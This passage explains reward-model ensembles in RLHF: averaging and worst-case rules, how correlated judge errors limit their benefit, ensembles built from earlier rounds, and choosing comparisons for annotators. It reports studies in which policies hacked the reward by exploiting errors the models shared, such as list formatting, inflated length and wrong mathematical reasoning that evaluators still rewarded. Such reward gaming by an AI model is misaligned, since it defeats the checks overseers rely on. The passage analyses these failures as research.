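A developer could also have a different reward model label each round of a summed stack. With ten exact critics and β = 1, the exponent contains ten times the gold reward. If one reward model labels every round, the error in the exponent has a standard deviation of 10. With ten reward models, it falls to 7.4 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 3.2 if their errors are independent. A mistake that all ten models share is still multiplied by ten.

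Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't require normal distributions. They assume that the reward models are independent draws from one source, such as repeated training runs. The gap in gold reward between a policy steered by the average of n reward models and one steered by the source's mean reward model shrinks as 1/√n. If the mean reward model overrates length, averaging more models won't remove that bias.

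The theorem's bound also gets much weaker as the total weight B grows. In the worst case, it is proportional to B · exp(2BR), where R is the largest possible absolute score. With R = 1, this factor is about 7 at B = 1 and about 110,000 at B = 5. A deep summed stack could therefore need a very large number of reward models for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

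### Early experiments with ensembles

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with open models and groups of five proxy reward models. The models in each group learned from the same comparisons and differed only in random seed, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the output layer. In one condition, a quarter of the labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement between annotators.

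The researchers combined the reward models' scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimisation). Suppose four models score a response at 1 and the fifth scores it at 4. The mean is 1.6 and the lowest score is 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean gives 0.88. If all five models wrongly score the response at 4, all three methods give 4.

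With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The two cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy.

PPO optimised more strongly against the reward models. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it entirely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Coste and colleagues found that these benefits added to those of larger reward models and more data.

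Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five copies of a language model with different seeds and turned each into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards with ensembles whose members differed only in the last stage of training. All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test comparisons. Yet when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

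The extra diversity helped. On a summarisation task, best-of-n beat the unoptimised model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

But all five members of even the more diverse ensemble shared some mistakes, and the policies learned to exploit them during reinforcement learning. The policy trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries and led the policy to copy more of the original text. Training for factual accuracy led to shorter summaries that left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summaries less informative.

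Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members score borderline cases near their training data differently but extrapolate in the same way far from it. If so, an ensemble protects a stack least when the stack has moved furthest from that data. The model used to measure reward hacking can also share the ensemble's errors. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data detected less reward hacking than a language model that was not trained on it.

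### How correlated the errors are

Recent measurements suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is only slightly pessimistic. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences, each already labelled by 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula above, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 2.6.

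All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model at 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of such gaps, even when Kohli gave the weighting methods the correct answers. The nine judges were equivalent to two independent judges on a test of which of two responses is better, a task closer to a reward model's job.

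Choosing models from different families helps a little. On a product-labelling task, *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different ones. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, although the panel still outperformed each of its members.

These studies counted right and wrong answers from general-purpose language models. Afrin and Shihab instead studied continuous scores from reward models and similar judges, and estimated that four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. They also had judges choose among 32 attempted solutions to each school mathematics problem. Averaging five judges' scores picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did on average, and the chosen solutions' scores were less inflated. No more sophisticated way of combining the scores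 clearly beat the plain average, but differences were hard to detect because the small model that wrote the solutions got only 3% of them right.

Shared errors can also make an ensemble fail during longer training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from the judgments of several evaluators instead of one. Its reward rose more smoothly, but as with a single evaluator, accuracy on school mathematics eventually collapsed while reward kept rising. The model had found reasoning patterns that most evaluators rewarded even when the answer was wrong.

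Combining reward models has worked better in at least one other field. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) trained models to fill in missing parts of images and found that combining the choices of several reward models gave the best results across its benchmarks. It attributes this to the individual models' biases, for example in brightness and colour, cancelling out. Image reward models may differ more from one another than language models do, though the paper doesn't report the correlation that would test this.

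### Reward models from different rounds

Each round of iterated RLHF produces a reward model, so the models can be combined into an ensemble without training extra ones. Wolf and colleagues expected that averaging them might match the benefit of pooling the comparisons. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging was no better than using the newest model alone.

A likely reason is that the older models were much less accurate on the current policy's responses. Each had trained on responses from a different policy, and the first had seen only base-policy responses. The formula above assumes that all members are equally accurate, and when they aren't, averaging can increase the error. Suppose the newest model's errors on current responses have a variance of 1, an older model's have a variance of 4, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The average of the two has an error variance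 of (1 + 4 + 2 · 0.5 · 1 · 2)/4 = 1.75, compared with 1 for the newest model alone.

Averaging the scores and taking the lowest both worked much better with 160-million-parameter reward models, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling the comparisons. Larger reward models probably generalise better from one policy's responses to another's. If the older model's variance in the example falls from 4 to 1.5, the average has a variance of 0.93 and is slightly better than the newest model. At the example's correlation, the older model is worth including only if its variance is below about 1.7.

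Pooling avoids this problem because a single network learns from all the comparisons and can use the recent ones where they apply, but each round's training set is larger than the last. Averaging scores requires running every old reward model on every response. That would take a lot of compute in PPO, but a stack needs the reward model only to label training data, so a developer who steers with critics could run more reward models.

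### Choosing what people compare

A developer with several reward models might send people the responses on which the models disagree most. But disagreement reveals only the part of the error that averaging already reduces. Following Afrin and Shihab, if reward models differ only in their errors, the expected variance among the scores of n models is σ²(1 − ρ)(n − 1)/n. For four models with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance among the scores is 0.375, and the error variance of their average is 0.625. If the correlation ρ rises to 0.9, the variance among the scores falls to 0.075 while the error variance of the average rises to 0.925, so the models seem more trustworthy even though their average is less accurate.

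If annotators see only the comparisons on which the reward models disagree, they would never see an invented quotation that every model overrates. Afrin and Shihab also cite an earlier study of language reward models in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing at random. An advantage of randomly sampling the stack's newest responses is that a mistake appears in the sample more often the more the stack exploits it.
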